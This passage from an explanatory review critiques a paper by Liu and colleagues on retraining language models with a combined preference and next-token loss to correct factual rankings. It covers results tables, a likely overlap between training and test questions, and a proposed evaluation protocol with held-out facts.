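The total loss is L_pref + λ × L_next, where λ sets the weight of the ordinary loss, L_next. The paper doesn't list a value for λ among its settings, which makes the method harder to reproduce.

The ordinary loss is needed because the preference loss responds only to the gap between the two answers. Take Graz at 0.17 and Vienna at 0.34, and suppose that training changes the probabilities in one of three ways:

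| Change | Graz | Vienna | Preference loss | Ordinary loss on "Graz" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 1.77 |
| Only Vienna falls | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.58 | 1.77 |
| Graz rises and Vienna falls | 0.34 | 0.068 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Both fall | 0.017 | 0.0034 | 0.58 | 4.07 |

In all three cases, Graz becomes ten times more probable relative to Vienna, so the preference loss is the same. In the last case, Graz itself becomes ten times less probable, and a third city can rank first. The ordinary loss prevents this by penalising a low probability for Graz itself.

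### Results with and without each loss

Liu and colleagues tested the method on base models and also trained with each loss alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Questions | Before | Preference loss alone | Ordinary loss alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PopQA | 13.05 | 9.67 | 29.97 | 37.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16.32 | 13.08 | 38.53 | 48.61 |
| Llama3-8B | PopQA | 23.66 | 15.68 | 13.40 | 50.16 |
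| Qwen3-4B | Wikidata | 20.65 | 33.84 | 37.42 | 46.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wikidata | 23.96 | 38.51 | 31.45 | 47.58 |
| Llama3-8B | Wikidata | 27.60 | 54.42 | 53.16 | 64.69 |

The combination was best in every row. For the two Qwen3 models on PopQA, however, training on the correct answers with the ordinary loss alone produced about 69% of the gain.

On PopQA, the preference loss alone made all three models worse. In Qwen3-4B, it also cut the hit ratio from 31.60% to 18.06%, so some true answers dropped out of the lists of 50 candidates, as one would expect if the probabilities of both true and false answers fell. On the Wikidata questions, the preference loss raised accuracy in all three models. Most of those questions have few plausible answers, so once training has made the common false ones less likely, fewer remain that could outrank the true answer.

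Training with the ordinary loss alone lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on PopQA from 23.66% to 13.40%, although the same training nearly doubled its accuracy on Wikidata. The PopQA result looks like a failed training run. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for every method for a fair comparison, but a learning rate that suits one loss may not suit another. The advantage of the combined loss for this model is therefore uncertain.

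The choice of false answers may matter too. When Liu and colleagues took them from the most popular answers in the data instead of the model's own frequent answers, they reported PopQA accuracy of 24.75% for Qwen3-4B and 35.47% for Qwen3-8B. Both figures are lower than with the ordinary loss alone, which would mean that training with badly chosen false answers is worse than training without them. But the starting scores in that comparison belong to EntityQuestions, so these figures may not be for PopQA either.

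The results only weakly support Liu and colleagues' case for repairing the ranking before post-training starts. The method improved the base Qwen3-4B only slightly more than the instruction-tuned version, by 24.6 points versus 22.5 on PopQA and by 25.6 versus 23.5 on the Wikidata questions.

They also ran the base Qwen3-4B on five general benchmarks before and after training, with these scores in percent:

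| Benchmark | Before | After PretrainRL | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 50.81 | 49.06 | 29.38 |
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 52.39 | 52.01 | 31.76 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.46 | 17.22 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.62 | 80.97 | 0.53 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 71.80 | 66.07 | 4.02 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as no noticeable decline. However, the score on BBH, which tests reasoning, fell by 5.7 points. BBH has several thousand questions, so that drop is too large to attribute to chance.

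Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage, but it is a weak baseline. Its score in school mathematics fell from 83.62% to 0.53%, which suggests that the model had stopped writing out its working and was giving a short answer to everything. The ordinary loss alone would be a more useful baseline, since it gave most of the PopQA gain in the Qwen3 models, but the paper doesn't report its effect on these benchmarks.

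### Whether the method uncovers facts or teaches them

Liu and colleagues describe the method as unlocking latent knowledge. If it only moved known answers up the model's list of 50 candidates, few new answers should appear there. Before training, Qwen3-4B listed the true answer for 31.60% of PopQA questions. After training, it answered 37.69% correctly, so at least 6 percentage points of that accuracy came from answers that had not been on its list. However, the accuracy and list scores don't seem to come from the same outputs.

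The hit ratio avoids this problem because it uses the lists both before and after retraining. It rose from 31.60% to 66.39%, so even if every true answer on the old lists stayed on the new ones, more than half of the true answers on the new lists were not there before. The ordinary loss alone raised the hit ratio to 60.36%, so the preference loss is not the main reason for the increase.

These numbers don't prove that the facts were new to the model, because an answer can be missing from the list and still be in the weights, as the probe results for instruction-tuned models suggest. But new learning is very likely, because Liu and colleagues appear to have trained the models on the same questions and answers they later used to test them. The appendix lists 12,518 PopQA questions as the evaluation data. They say they repeated PopQA three times to get about 38,000 training samples, which is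 close to three times 12,518 (37,554), and they describe no separate test set.

If so, the results mainly measure how many answers a model can memorise in a short training run. Qwen3-4B still missed 62% of the answers it had just trained on. The effect of model size fits this reading. Accuracy rose by 24.6 points in the 4-billion-parameter model, 32.3 points in the 8-billion one and 44.0 points in the 14-billion one (from 19.41% to 63.44%). Larger models learn new material from less text. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed 102 times as much generated text as original text to match retrieval, while a 1.7-billion one needed 813 times as much.

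EntityQuestions might have provided a better test, but the paper's figures for it conflict. The table of relations adds up to 174,797 questions, while the text mentions 1.75 million. One passage describes 17,000 training questions, each used twice, and another describes 8.7 million training pairs. If the 17,000 figure is right and the test covered the full set, most of the tested facts were not in the training data. Qwen3-4B's rise from 16.39% to 28.22% would then be good evidence that the method helps with facts outside the training data. If the models trained on all the questions, the rise would not be evidence of that.

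The method could plausibly help with facts outside the training set. Each default answer appears as a false answer for about a quarter of the questions in its category. If training on these questions makes Vienna less probable for composers in general, Graz could move up for Marrant even if no training question mentioned her. The same change would also make the true answer less probable for composers outside the training set who were born in Vienna. The main open question about the method is whether the gain exceeds the loss, because anyone who already has the true answer to every question could put the answers in a database instead.

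One experiment could test whether retraining uncovers facts the model already contains or teaches them to it. It would use subjects whose true answers rank equally low, and train the model on the true answer for half of them and on an equally common false answer for the rest. If the model learns the true answers much faster, the training is probably building on something already in the weights, but if it learns the false ones just as quickly, the training is probably teaching it new answers.

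### Editing single facts

Retraining on thousands of questions is excessive for correcting one wrong birthplace. Knowledge editing instead finds the weights most closely tied to a fact and changes them slightly, so that the model answers the prompt about Marrant with "Graz". Liu and colleagues point out that a large number of edits can weaken a model's general abilities and make it forget other facts. The editor must know the true answer in advance, and a successful edit doesn't show that the model contained the fact before. The editor also needs to test the model on other wordings of the question and on similar subjects, since changing one composer's birthplace could change the model's answers about others.

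### A protocol for judging any retraining method

A convincing test has to include facts that were not in the training data. The split that Kaplan and colleagues used is a good start, but for this purpose it needs to treat outranked and missing facts separately. The steps are:

1. Before training, sort the questions into facts the model answers correctly, outranked facts and missing facts, using the tests for whether a model holds a fact, with swapped subjects as a control.
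2. Split each group at random by subject, train on one half and hold out the other. Check that no held-out fact appears elsewhere in the training text, including in reverse.
3. Add invented facts to the held-out set. No method can uncover these, so any improvement on them comes from better guessing.
4. Train another copy of the model with the ordinary loss alone, on the same answers and with the same number of exposures, and choose the best learning rate for each method separately.
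5. Test every copy with the trained wording, with new wordings and, where only one answer is possible, in reverse.
6. Record the true answer's rank and total probability before and after, with the same beam size, stopping point and matching rule.
7. Run general benchmarks on every copy, including some that require written-out reasoning.

The held-out facts should include other relations, such as record labels when the training concerns birthplaces, and also facts with the same relation that have nothing to do with the corrected ones. Composers who really were born in Vienna need a group of their own, because they are the most likely to suffer. The pattern of results across the groups indicates what the training did:

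| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Trained facts improve, held-out ones do not | The model learned the individual answers |
| Held-out outranked facts improve, missing and invented ones do not | The model got better at recalling facts it held |
| All held-out groups improve by about the same amount | The model learned the answer format, or which answers are common in the question set |
| Trained facts improve only in the trained wording | The model memorised the question and answer as a string |
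| Held-out composers born in Vienna get worse | Training lowered Vienna for everyone |

A change in average accuracy can hide many changes in both directions, so it is better to count the questions that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong. If 60 held-out questions improve and 30 get worse, the difference is 30. As a rule of thumb, a difference is unlikely to be chance if it is more than twice the square root of the number of questions that changed. Here that threshold is 2 × √90, or about 19, so a difference of 30 is unlikely to be chance. The 30 new errors are also worth reading, since they may share a relation or an answer.

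The evaluation should compare ranks in the same way. If Graz moves from twentieth to second for a held-out composer born there, accuracy doesn't change, but the method has mostly worked. If Graz moves up equally for composers born elsewhere, the training has only made it a more likely answer for composers in general.

Developers who plan to turn the base model into an assistant should repeat the held-out tests after post-training. Ordinary instruction tuning lowered accuracy on known facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. The answers that retraining has only just moved into first place may be the most likely to lose that rank.
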